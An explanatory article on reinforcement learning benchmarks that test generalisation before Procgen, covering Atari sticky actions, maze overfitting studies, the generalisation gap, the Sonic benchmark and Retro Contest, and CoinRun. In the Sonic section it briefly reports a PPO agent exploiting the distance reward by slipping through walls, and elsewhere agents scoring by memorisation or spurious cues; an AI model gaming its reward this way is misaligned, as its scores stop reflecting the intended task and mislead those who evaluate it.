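# Reinforcement learning benchmarks before Procgen and how they measured generalisation

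## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to generalise, and why did standard benchmarks not test it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with agreed scoring rules. For most of the 2010s the best-known benchmarks were video games and simulated robots, and on nearly all of them researchers scored a program on the same game or robot it had practised with. Between April 2018 and November 2019, researchers released or adapted eight benchmarks that put programs into situations absent from their training. How well a program does in such situations is called generalisation, and these benchmarks can reveal it to varying degrees.

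In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, usually the picture on the screen) and picks an action, such as a joystick movement. It then receives a reward and a new observation. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given an observation. An episode is one playthrough, from a reset to a natural end such as the loss of the last life, and the return is the total reward over an episode. A level is one playable instance of an environment, such as a stage, a maze, a floor of a building or an arrangement of objects. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's many internal numbers. The network can store a lot of information about particular levels, so a high score on those levels can come from memory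 as well as from skill.

### Atari scores and memorised action sequences

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced the field's standard platform, which lets programs play games written for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. The aim was to evaluate general agents, meaning that one learning algorithm should be able to learn many different games without hints about any of them. Researchers trained a new agent on each game and reported how well it played that same game. The deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring, became well known in 2015 for reaching human level on a large fraction of the games under this procedure. Rainbow, which combines several later improvements to DQN, became a standard baseline, as did PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the policy directly.

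An algorithm can be general even if the agents it produces are not. It might produce a separate agent that plays each of sixty games well, but no agent that could still play its own game if the walls were moved. The usual Atari protocol could not detect this failure.

Standard benchmarks left out a test of generalisation for a defensible reason. Reinforcement learning developed around the idea of an agent that keeps learning in the environment where it acts, so there was no point at which training stopped and testing began. For this reason, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of how researchers used the platform, recommended that papers report the average score over the last episodes of training, with no separate evaluation phase. It also recommended tuning an algorithm's settings on some games and evaluating it on others, but the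 agent would still train on every game it was scored on. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) criticised the field for tending to "train on the test set".

The Atari console also had no source of randomness, and on the original platform every episode of a game started in the same state. The same sequence of joystick movements therefore always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence, without using the picture on the screen.

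To show how far an agent could get by replaying memorised actions, Machado and colleagues ran a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute. It stores its past actions and observations as a tree and works out the reward along each branch. Because the games don't vary, one visit to a branch is enough to learn its exact value. The Brute then replays the best branch it has found, occasionally trying a random action in search of a better one. After 50 million frames of play, it averaged 6,909 points in *Asterix*, against 3,501 for DQN, and 1,432 in *Space Invaders*, against 673. DQN scored higher in the other three games compared, including *Freeway*, where it averaged 32.2 against the Brute's 1.1. In an earlier trial with different scoring rules, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

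Their remedy was sticky actions, which means that at each time step the emulator carries out the agent's chosen action with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. A memorised list of actions soon stops matching the state of the game, while an agent that responds to the screen can correct itself. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in *Asterix* and from 1,432 to 148 in *Space Invaders*. DQN's scores hardly changed, going from 3,501 to 3,123 in *Asterix* and from 673 to 687 in *Space Invaders*, so it had learned more than a fixed list of movements.

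But sticky actions do not change the game itself. The layout and the enemies' behaviour stay the same, so an agent may learn things that are true only of that layout and behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained with sticky actions for 200 million frames had often done this. In *Pong*, for instance, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's position to aim. Blüml and colleagues altered the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This makes the game no harder for a person, but agents that rely on the paddle play worse. Across 17 games, the performance of every type of agent they tested dropped significantly on the altered versions, though IMPALA stayed above human level on average.

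The older protocol is still in use. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses sticky actions and reports the average return over the final tenth of training, without separate evaluation phases.

### Mazes with a separate test set

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) used mazes to test how much an agent can memorise when its environment contains randomness. The mazes were procedurally generated, meaning that an algorithm made them instead of a designer. The algorithm built each maze from a seed, the number that determines which maze it produces, so the study could train agents on some seeds and test them on others.

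In the simplest version, the agent moves through a 9-by-9 room that contains only five objects. Two are worth +1 each, two are worth −1 each, and the fifth is worth 0.1 and ends the episode. An agent that has not taken the fifth object within 200 steps receives a penalty of −1. The best possible return is 2.1, and an untrained agent should score below zero. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes while a separate copy of the agent played test mazes without learning from them.

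| Training mazes | Average return on training mazes | Average return on held-out mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Each figure is an average over the three agents with the best training scores in that setting. All of them used convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. An Atari-style report would contain only the training column, which is the same in every row. The top row shows overfitting, which means that the agents do well on their training levels by means that fail on new ones.

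The type of network affected generalisation too. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the picture, which suits a maze where a diamond is worth the same wherever it lies. Fully connected networks also scored 2.1 in training on 1,000 mazes, but only 1.6 on held-out ones.

In a harsher experiment, Zhang and colleagues flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability one half in each training maze, and kept the result fixed for that maze. A diamond might be worth +1 in one maze and −1 in the next, so agents had no general rule to learn and could score well only by memorising. With 1,000 such mazes, the convolutional agents averaged 2.0 in training and −0.1 on held-out mazes with normal rewards. With 10,000, they still averaged 1.2 in training.

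The same team then tried two remedies from Atari, sticky actions and random starting positions, but neither reliably detected overfitting. When trained agents replayed their training mazes with one or both, the agents from the top row of the table kept their high scores. Recordings of individual episodes suggest that a repeated action pushes the agent only a square or so off its route, to a square it has probably passed through while exploring. One agent trained on only 10 mazes still collected nearly all the available reward in a training maze at a stickiness of 0.99, where the maze almost always carried out the action the agent had chosen one step earlier. Random starts disturb an agent more, and the same agent, put down elsewhere in that maze, stayed stuck in a corner until time ran out. But an agent that had memorised 1,000 mazes with random rewards coped with a new starting point because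 it had learned to navigate along the way.

Random starts and sticky actions have a more mixed record in preventing overfitting. Training with either raised test scores somewhat in the mazes, but serious overfitting remained. Randomness helped more in CoinRun, a generated platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) reported that replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its results on new levels more than any of the standard regularisation methods tried. Noise in training may help, by an amount that depends on the game, but only testing on new levels can show whether it has.

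### The generalisation gap

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) treats an environment as a family of related problems indexed by a variable c, which it calls the context. In a maze game c is the seed, while in a simulated robot it might be physical quantities such as mass and friction. The context stays fixed during an episode but may change between episodes. A level distribution is the set of levels a generator can produce and the probability of each. Held-out levels are those that researchers use only for testing.

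Write R(π, c) for the average return of policy π on level c. The generalisation gap is then

gap(π) = mean of R(π, c) over the training levels − mean of R(π, c) over the held-out levels.

Suppose an agent averages 9, 10 and 8 on its three training levels and 7, 3 and 5 on three held-out ones. The means are 9 and 5, so the gap is 4. In the mazes, the gap was 2.2 after training on 10 levels, 0.9 after 100 and 0.1 after 1,000. In the usual Atari protocol, agents are tested on the levels they trained on, so the gap is zero whatever the agent has learned.

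A small gap does not by itself show that an agent plays well. An agent that averages 4 on both sets of levels has a gap of zero but still plays new levels worse than the agent in the example above. An agent that presses buttons at random will also have a gap near zero. If the held-out levels happen to be easier than the training levels, the gap will make the agent seem to generalise better than it does. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend using the gap only to supplement the held-out score.

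Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should also measure how a random policy scores on the same levels. In one maze-like game, Heist, PPO agents with a modest amount of training averaged 2.88 on held-out levels while random play averaged 3.15, a difference within the noise. Such an agent shows little skill on new levels, whatever its generalisation gap.

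### What can differ between training and test

Two benchmarks can both report results on "new levels" and still measure different abilities, depending on whether the agent may keep learning during the test. In a zero-shot test, researchers freeze the policy before the agent plays, as Cobbe and colleagues did with CoinRun, so the score reflects what the agent already knows. A few-shot test allows a limited amount of further learning on the new level. The benchmark of Nichol and colleagues, for example, gives the agent 1 million time steps on each test level. The score then also reflects how fast the agent learns, so few-shot tests suit research on meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that a new one takes less time to learn. An agent that plays a new level poorly at first but well after an hour's practice could rank low on a zero-shot test and high on a few-shot test.

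Where the new levels come from matters just as much. Within-distribution generalisation is success on new levels from the same distribution as the training levels. The maze results above show this kind, since the same generator made the training and test levels. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on levels that the training distribution would never or hardly ever produce.

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) measured both in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calling them interpolation and extrapolation. They took six simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop, and varied physical quantities in them. Each problem had a default, a random and an extreme version. For a swinging pendulum, the default length was 1. The random version drew a length between 0.75 and 1.25 for each episode, and the extreme version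 drew it from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 1.25 to 1.5. They measured interpolation by training and testing on the random version. Their extrapolation score was the geometric mean of the success rates from training on default and testing on random, training on default and testing on extreme, and training on random and testing on extreme.

On average, PPO succeeded in 78% of episodes when it trained and tested on the default version, 71% on interpolation and 48% on extrapolation. Results varied widely between tasks. On the hopping robot, PPO's three figures were 86%, 40% and 10%. On the pole-balancing task, another standard algorithm, A2C, succeeded in 100% of interpolation episodes and 94% of extrapolation episodes.

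The ordering is believable, but the size of the drop is weaker evidence. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle on the random one and fail on the extreme one. Their extrapolation score also combines the difficulty of going beyond the training range with the difficulty of handling any variation at all, because two of its three parts test agents trained on a single fixed environment. Still, an agent can handle new cases inside the range it trained on and fail just outside it, and a test set from the training generator will not reveal this.

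Finally, a test may use new levels of a known task or a new task. A new maze with the same objects and the same goal is a new level. If the agent must now open a drawer where it used to push a block, the task has changed, because different behaviour earns the reward. Some cases fall between the two. Many Atari games had switches for alternative modes and difficulties, which can alter a game's dynamics or add actions, and Machado and colleagues made these available on the platform in 2017. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) describes agents that trained for 50 million frames on a game's default setting and then played other settings of the same game. They generalised poorly even when the settings looked very similar. Nichol and colleagues pointed out that entirely different Atari games may have little in common for an agent to transfer, so a failure there is harder to attribute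 to the agent.

The designers of the eight benchmarks chose differently on all of these points, and some of them had other main purposes than measuring generalisation. In order of appearance:

- **April 2018:** Sonic, with levels from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games
- **June 2018:** GVG-AI, an existing collection of simple two-dimensional games, to which researchers added level generators
- **December 2018:** CoinRun, a procedurally generated platform game
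- **February 2019:** Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional climb through generated floors
- **August 2019:** bsuite, a set of small diagnostic experiments
- **September 2019:** Animal-AI, with tests adapted from research on animal cognition
- **October 2019:** Meta-World, 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm
- **November 2019:** Safety Gym, simulated robots that must reach goals while avoiding hazards

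## Can the levels of a commercial video game serve as a training set and a test set? (Sonic)

The Sonic benchmark took its levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games for the Sega Genesis console, in which the player steers a hedgehog through a landscape seen from the side, usually towards the right. Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI built it mainly for research on meta-learning and on transfer, which means using what an agent learned on one task to do better on another. Earlier transfer studies had mostly used either small made-up tasks, which made their algorithms hard to compare, or Atari games, which are very different from one another. The stages of a commercial platform game share the same controls and physics and are hard enough to hold a person's interest, but there are only dozens of them, which turned out to be a serious weakness.

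### New layouts in familiar scenery

Each Sonic game consists of zones, and most zones contain two or three acts. The acts of a zone tend to share textures and objects but have different layouts. Nichol and colleagues treated each act as a level and left out acts that contained only a boss fight or did not suit their reward, which left 58. For the test set, they randomly picked zones with more than one act, then randomly picked one act from each. This gave 11 test levels and 47 training levels. Act 2 of Green Hill Zone, for example, is a test level, while Acts 1 and 3 are training levels.

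An agent trained on the training levels therefore finds mostly familiar objects in new arrangements on the test levels. The split does not test how the agent would handle a zone whose scenery and machinery are all new. It comes closest to testing within-distribution generalisation, but the term fits only loosely because people designed the levels one by one, and no generator defines how likely each kind of level is.

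To run the games, the team built Gym Retro, software that turns old console games into reinforcement learning environments. It runs the original game in an emulator and adds snapshots of the game at the start of each level, the locations in the console's memory of values such as the score, and rules for giving reward and ending an episode. The agent receives the same picture as a human player and presses combinations of the console's buttons about 15 times a second. Each action starts one frame late with probability 0.25, which is a milder version of Atari's sticky actions.

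### A reward for running right

An episode ends when Sonic loses a life, reaches the finishing point or has played for 4,500 time steps, about five minutes. The return is

return = 9,000 × (distance to the right of the start ÷ distance from start to finish) + completion bonus.

If Sonic finishes the level at time step t, the completion bonus is 1,000 × (1 − t/4,500); otherwise it is zero. An agent that dies halfway along a level gets 4,500 points, and one that finishes in 1,500 time steps, or 100 seconds, gets 9,000 + 667 = 9,667. Because progress is divided by the length of the level, long and short levels offer the same number of points for progress.

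The agent receives the distance part of the reward as it moves, gaining a little for every step to the right and losing a little for every step to the left. This gives a learning algorithm plenty of feedback, but it can be misleading. In Act 2 of Labyrinth Zone, Sonic runs right, meets a dead end and has to go back a long way to find another route. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back to the same total reward, which is 300 to 450 time steps for an agent.

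Nichol and colleagues therefore changed the reward when training their own learning agents. The new reward was given only when Sonic got further right than he had been before in that episode, with no penalty for backtracking. This improved results considerably, but the reward still didn't indicate when to turn round. A PPO agent trained on Labyrinth Zone Act 2 and the other training levels averaged only 1,338 points there.

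Agents could also exploit the distance reward. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced a competition based on the benchmark, showed a PPO agent that had learned to slip through the walls of a level to get further right.

### Eighteen hours on each test level

Researchers may use the training levels as much or as little as they like. The algorithm then gets 1 million time steps on each test level, about 18 hours of play. Nothing it learns on one test level may carry over to another. Its score for a level is the average return over every episode in those 18 hours, and its benchmark score is the mean of its scores on the 11 test levels.

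Because the score is averaged over the whole period, early failures lower it. If two agents both finish at 5,000 points per episode, but one got there after an hour and the other after 15 hours, the quicker learner scores much higher. Nichol and colleagues considered the time limit the most important part of the procedure, because with unlimited time an algorithm could learn every test level from scratch without needing the training levels. They wanted something easier than a zero-shot test, and chose a million time steps because existing algorithms could make some progress in that time.

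### What practice on other levels added

The simplest way to use the training levels is joint training, in which one network learns to play all of them. For PPO, the team ran 188 copies of the game at once, four for each training level, and averaged what the copies learned at every update so that no level dominated. For Rainbow, they used 32 graphics processors, each running eight games that switched to a random training level every episode. They then fine-tuned the network on each test level, starting from the jointly trained weights and following the usual test rules. They also tried Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm, but it did worse than plain joint training.

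For comparison, they ran PPO and Rainbow from scratch on the test levels and wrote JERK ("Just Enough Retained Knowledge"), a program that has no neural network and ignores the screen. JERK runs right for 100 time steps at a time, jumping now and then. If its total reward has not grown, it runs left for 70 time steps, still jumping, and then tries again. After each episode it stores its button presses up to the moment of highest reward. Before the next episode it decides at random whether to explore again or replay the stored sequence with the best average result. The chance of a replay starts at 25% and rises steadily, so that JERK only replays in the last quarter of the test. It is similar to the Brute, but adapted to a game with some randomness.

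Four people also played each test level for an hour, after two hours of practice on the training levels.

| Player | Average score over the test period | Score at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,438 | – |
| PPO, joint training | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Rainbow, joint training | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| Rainbow, from scratch | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| JERK | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| PPO, from scratch | 1,489 | 1,755 |

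People scored more than twice as high as the best algorithm, even though they had one hour per level and it had eighteen. An algorithm's average beat the human average only on Green Hill Zone, where joint PPO scored 8,769 and people scored 8,166.

Joint training more than doubled PPO's score, which is good evidence that something useful carried over from the training levels. It raised Rainbow's score by only 8%, and by the end of the test period Rainbow agents scored about 3,700 with or without joint training. For Rainbow, practice on other levels seems to have given an early advantage that disappeared with further learning.

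An agent could also do poorly on a test level with familiar scenery. The joint PPO agent finished training with 9,668 points, close to the maximum, on Act 1 of Angel Island Zone, a training level. On Act 2, a test level, it averaged 3,283 points even with fine-tuning, slightly less than Rainbow scored when trained from scratch.

JERK's result is more awkward for the benchmark. It beat PPO from scratch overall, and on three of the 11 test levels (in Hydrocity, Metropolis and Star Light Zones) it beat every learning algorithm, including the jointly trained ones. A program with 18 hours on one level can evidently get a respectable score by finding a decent sequence of button presses and repeating it.

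Nichol and colleagues also tested the joint PPO agent at intervals during its joint training. After about 50 million time steps, its scores on the training levels kept rising, but its scores on the test levels after fine-tuning stopped improving, which they took as the start of overfitting. Its zero-shot scores on the test levels had hardly risen since the first few million steps. Between those two points, joint training helped the agent learn new levels faster but did little to improve its play on them before fine-tuning, so a purely zero-shot benchmark would have missed most of the gain.

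### How much can eleven levels show?

The most important comparison for the benchmark's purpose is between joint PPO, the best method that used the training levels, and Rainbow trained from scratch, the best method that did not. Joint PPO led by 379 points. The calculation below tests how well 11 levels support that lead. It is this reference's own and uses the per-level scores that Nichol and colleagues published.

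| Test level | Rainbow, from scratch | PPO, joint training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Hill, Act 2 | 6,332 | 8,769 | +2,437 |
| Hill Top, Act 2 | 2,848 | 4,290 | +1,442 |
| Spring Yard, Act 1 | 1,788 | 2,993 | +1,205 |
| Scrap Brain, Act 1 | 879 | 1,635 | +756 |
| Hydrocity, Act 1 | 886 | 1,250 | +363 |
| Metropolis, Act 3 | 1,178 | 1,410 | +231 |
| Flying Battery, Act 2 | 1,658 | 1,513 | −144 |
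| Lava Reef, Act 1 | 2,624 | 2,409 | −215 |
| Angel Island, Act 2 | 3,576 | 3,283 | −293 |
| Casino Night, Act 2 | 6,045 | 5,410 | −635 |
| Star Light, Act 3 | 2,422 | 1,445 | −977 |
| **Mean** | **2,749** | **3,128** | **+379** |

(The differences come from the unrounded scores.)

Joint PPO wins on 6 levels and loses on 5. The differences have a standard deviation of about 1,008 points, so the standard error of the average lead is about 304 points (1,008/√11). This estimates how much the lead would vary from one random set of 11 levels to another. The lead is only 1.2 times its standard error, and researchers usually want a ratio of about 2 before they trust a difference. Removing just one level, Green Hill Zone, reduces the lead to 173 points.

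The published error margins are much smaller, 117 points for joint PPO and 102 for Rainbow, because they reflect how much the scores vary between repeat runs on the same 11 levels. They give some reason to think that joint PPO is better on those levels, but they cannot show that it would be better on other Sonic levels, which is what a test set is meant to measure.

Eleven levels are enough to detect a large effect. Joint PPO beat PPO from scratch on 10 of them, by 1,639 points on average, with a standard error of about 562. But most improvements to an algorithm are smaller. If the differences between levels stayed as large as in the table, a lead of 379 points would need nearly 30 test levels to reach twice its standard error. That is about half of the 58 levels, which would leave far fewer for training.

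Two members of the Sonic team, Christopher Hesse and John Schulman, later co-wrote a paper that made a similar criticism, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). They wrote that agents had struggled to generalise from so few training levels and that progress had been hard to measure, a problem that CoinRun addressed by generating its levels.

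### The Retro Contest

Another drawback of taking a published test set from a commercial game is that anyone with a copy of the game can train on the test levels. The Retro Contest, which OpenAI ran from April to June 2018, avoided this by testing on new levels. Contestants could train on whatever they liked, and OpenAI then gave each entry a million time steps on every test level.

According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* results (2018), 923 teams registered and 229 submitted solutions. During the contest, a leaderboard ranked the teams on five rough levels that OpenAI had made with a level editor. Teams submitted about 20 times each and could watch videos of their agents on these levels, so they could easily have tuned their entries to the levels. For the final ranking, OpenAI ran the top ten entries three times each on 11 different levels, which skilled designers had made for the purpose.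 The order changed only slightly, so overfitting to the leaderboard cannot have been severe among the leaders.

| Entry | Final score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Dharmaraja | 4,692 | Joint PPO, modified |
| mistake | 4,446 | Rainbow from scratch, modified |
| aborg | 4,430 | Joint PPO, modified |
| OpenAI baseline | 4,070 | Joint PPO |
| OpenAI baseline | 3,843 | Joint Rainbow |
| OpenAI baseline | 3,498 | Rainbow from scratch |

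These scores come from different levels, so they do not show progress over the earlier ones. The baselines finished in the same order as before, which is some evidence that joint PPO's lead over Rainbow was real.

Dharmaraja, a team of six from Alibaba and Nanjing University, gave joint PPO colour images instead of greyscale ones, more button combinations, and an extra reward for reaching new parts of the game. Aborg, a one-man team, added training levels from Sonic games for two other consoles, changed the network and tuned the settings for fast learning. Performance sometimes got worse during the first 150,000 time steps of fine-tuning, so he adjusted the learning rate to prevent this.

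The team Mistake came second without using the training levels. Its two members, graduate students in Beijing, added a layer to Rainbow's network and changed some of its settings. They also tried joint training, but it made their results worse. Their modifications added 948 points to the score of Rainbow trained from scratch, while joint training added 345 to OpenAI's own version of Rainbow. OpenAI was surprised that some of the top entries were simply tuned versions of its baselines. Careful tuning could make up for having no earlier experience, so a team's rank in this transfer contest was a poor measure of how well its agent used the training levels.

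### Doubts about the benchmark, and what became of it

Nichol and colleagues had listed four possible flaws, which they thought only further work could confirm or rule out. One was that an algorithm might solve a Sonic level in far fewer than a million time steps without any transfer. No contest entry came close to that, since the winner got less than half of the available 10,000 points, but mistake's result suggests that the worry was reasonable.

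They also feared that tricks specific to Sonic would outperform general methods, but the top three entries all extended general algorithms. Dharmaraja tried some Sonic-specific ideas, which did not work.

Their remaining concerns were that exploration strategies that suit Sonic might be useless elsewhere, and that mastering a Sonic level takes some memorisation, so the benchmark might favour algorithms that memorise quickly over ones that would do well on other tasks. JERK illustrates both concerns, because running right and backing up when stuck makes sense only in a game like this one, and the algorithm relies on replaying sequences. Even PPO and Rainbow relied on some human knowledge of the game, which went into the altered reward and a list of seven useful button combinations.

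Later researchers made more use of the software than of the test. For *Sonic to knuckles*, Hamilton, Schlemmer and colleagues (2020) built their own task from *Sonic 3 & Knuckles* and used it to compare two transfer methods. OpenAI had already expanded the platform in May 2018 from about 100 games to more than 1,000, so that researchers could study the harder problem of generalising between games (*Gym Retro*, 2018). OpenAI's *Gym Retro* repository does not include the commercial games, so researchers have to obtain those themselves. OpenAI archived the repository in May 2026, but volunteers maintain a successor, which Poliquin (2026) describes in *Stable Retro, a maintained fork of OpenAI's gym-retro*.

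Recent projects use this collection mainly as a large source of varied games. For *AdaWorld*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded video from 1,016 environments in Gym Retro and Procgen to help train a world model, a network that predicts what the screen will show after a given action. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) labelled 974 of the games by features such as their controls, also to train world models.

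Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *IPR-1*, split their training and test sets by whole games instead of levels. They assembled 1,000 games, 863 of them from Stable Retro, and held out 50 for testing. Their agent combines a world model with a vision-language model. As they trained it on progressively larger sets of games, its scores on the 50 test games rose steadily, without any further learning on those games.

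## How many levels must an agent train on before it can play new ones? (CoinRun)

The Sonic benchmark had only 58 levels to divide between training and test, too few to show how training on hundreds or thousands of levels would change an agent's play on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released CoinRun in December 2018 to measure this. CoinRun generates its levels, so researchers can make as many as they want. The best agents had to train on several thousand levels before they played new ones almost as well as familiar ones. In 2021 other researchers moved the coin that agents were trained to collect, and agents trained on 100,000 levels mostly ran past it.

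### A simple game with four billion levels

In CoinRun the character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right. Saws, pacing enemies and chasms along the way can kill it. An episode ends when the agent gets the coin, dies or has played for 1,000 time steps. A good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps. The coin is the only reward and always has the same value, so an agent's score is the percentage of episodes in which it gets the coin.

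The generator builds each level from one of 2³² seeds (about 4.3 billion). It first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear.

The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour picture centred on the character. A still picture does not show how fast the character is moving, which matters for timing a jump, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares in the top left corner to indicate horizontal and vertical speed. Agents that instead saw several frames at once, or whose network had a memory, also learned adequately, but they learned more slowly and did worse on new levels.

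Cobbe and colleagues kept the game this easy so that existing algorithms could play it nearly perfectly with enough levels and training time. If an agent does badly after training on 100 levels, a shortage of levels is therefore the likely cause. In Sonic, a low score could just as well mean that the game was too hard.

### The generalisation curve

A generalisation curve plots an agent's scores on training levels and on new levels against the number of levels it trained on. To draw one for CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues made nine training sets. Eight contained between 100 and 16,000 levels. The ninth was unlimited, so the agent saw a new level in practically every episode, about 2 million levels in all.

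They trained a separate agent on each set with PPO. Every agent played for 256 million time steps, so an agent with 100 levels saw each of them many more times than an agent with 16,000. To test zero-shot, within-distribution generalisation, they then froze the agent and averaged its score separately over 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on new levels. They repeated the experiment five times with fresh training sets.

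The experiment used two networks. Nature-CNN is the network of three convolutional layers that DQN used for Atari. The other, from a learning system called IMPALA, is deeper and has residual connections, which let information skip layers. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
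| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

For the IMPALA network, the generalisation gap shrinks from 33 percentage points with 100 training levels to 19 with 500 and 2 with 4,000. The Sonic benchmark had 47 training levels, fewer than CoinRun's smallest training set.

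Nature-CNN is another example of how the gap alone can mislead. With 16,000 training levels, its gap is under 2 points, about the same as IMPALA's with 4,000, but its success rate on new levels is 10 percentage points lower than IMPALA's with the same training set. The gap closes partly because Nature-CNN's training score falls. The network can fit 100 levels almost perfectly, but even with unlimited levels it solves only about 90%.

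Nature-CNN and IMPALA both solved two thirds of new levels after training on 100, but their results differed greatly after training on 4,000. Size does not explain the difference, since Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, counted about 600,000 parameters in Nature-CNN and 622,000 in IMPALA. A better network evidently cannot make up for having only 100 levels. When the same researchers trained 16 networks, most of them designed for image recognition, on 100 CoinRun levels, all of them earned 9 or 10 of a possible 10 points in training but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new levels.

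These measurements are much more precise than Sonic's. At a success rate of 80%, the random choice of 10,000 test levels gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. Results also vary between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 1 point for IMPALA trained on 500 levels. IMPALA's 10-point lead over Nature-CNN at 500 levels is much larger than this variation.

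Cobbe and colleagues compared methods on a fixed set of 500 training levels, where the gap between training and test scores was wide enough for improvements to show. They regarded training on unlimited levels as a reasonable substitute, since every score would then come from a new level and no separate test would be needed. They preferred a fixed set because an agent with unlimited levels can improve its score by learning faster, and settings that speed up learning may do little for generalisation.

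### Two games that need more levels

The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game, as two other games in the same study show. Both require the agent to remember where it has been, so Cobbe and colleagues added an LSTM, a network with memory, to the IMPALA network.

In RandomMazes, the agent has 500 time steps to find the goal in a maze between 3 and 25 squares wide, and sees only the 9-by-9 patch around it. After training on 1,000 mazes, agents solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap was still 12 percentage points with 16,000 mazes, and fell to 1 point with 64,000. Zhang and colleagues had found 1,000 training levels enough in their small, fully visible rooms.

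CoinRun-Platforms scatters several coins over the platforms of a larger level, so the agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Each coin is worth 1 point and collecting them all earns another 9. Cobbe and colleagues trained each agent for 2 billion time steps.

| Training levels | Average return on training levels | Average return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
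| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

The gap between the scores on training levels and new levels has almost closed by 6,400 training levels, but the score on new levels rises another 4.5 points as more are added. More surprisingly, the score on training levels falls at first and then rises again. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, performance on the training set generally gets worse as the set grows, because there is more to fit.

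Cobbe and colleagues attributed the rise to an implicit curriculum. Some generated levels are much easier than others, so an agent can learn a skill on an easy level, such as jumping over a monster, and then use it on a level that would have been too hard at first. With more levels, an agent also gains more from learning skills that work on many of them, and these skills help on the training levels too. The curves fit this explanation, but Cobbe and colleagues did not test it separately, for example by removing the easy levels. RandomMazes agents also scored higher in training with more levels, rising from 92% with 1,000 mazes to 99% with 16,000, and a 3-by-3 maze is clearly useful practice for a larger one.

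Even the agents trained on unlimited levels had not finished learning CoinRun-Platforms. After about 6 billion time steps, their average return levelled off near 20. The scores in the table therefore depend on both how quickly agents learn from each training set and how well they generalise.

### What reduced overfitting

Because most benchmarks had no separate test levels, researchers in reinforcement learning had little reason to use the standard remedies for overfitting from supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues tried four of these, known as regularisation methods, on IMPALA agents with 500 training levels:

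- **L2 regularisation** adds a penalty for large weights in the network, which discourages it from relying heavily on a few details. The best penalty of those tried was 0.0001.
- **Dropout** switches off a random share of the network's units during training. A share of 10% worked best, but dropout reduced the gap less than the L2 penalty did.
- **Data augmentation** alters the pictures the agent sees. The study used a version of a method called Cutout, which covers several rectangles of each picture with random colours.
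- **Batch normalisation** rescales the signals inside the network using averages over a batch of training examples.

All four methods improved play on new levels. Combining the L2 penalty, augmentation and batch normalisation did only slightly better than the best of them alone, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the methods address much the same problem.

Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these four. Cobbe and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, which gave similar improvements. They either replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one at some time steps, or raised PPO's entropy bonus, a training reward for keeping the probabilities of different actions spread out. These agents trained for 512 million time steps, twice as long as those with the L2 penalty, so the comparison between the two kinds of method is not quite even. Combining the two sources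 of randomness with other forms of regularisation brought little success, for reasons Cobbe and colleagues could not identify.

### Why do agents overfit to so many levels?

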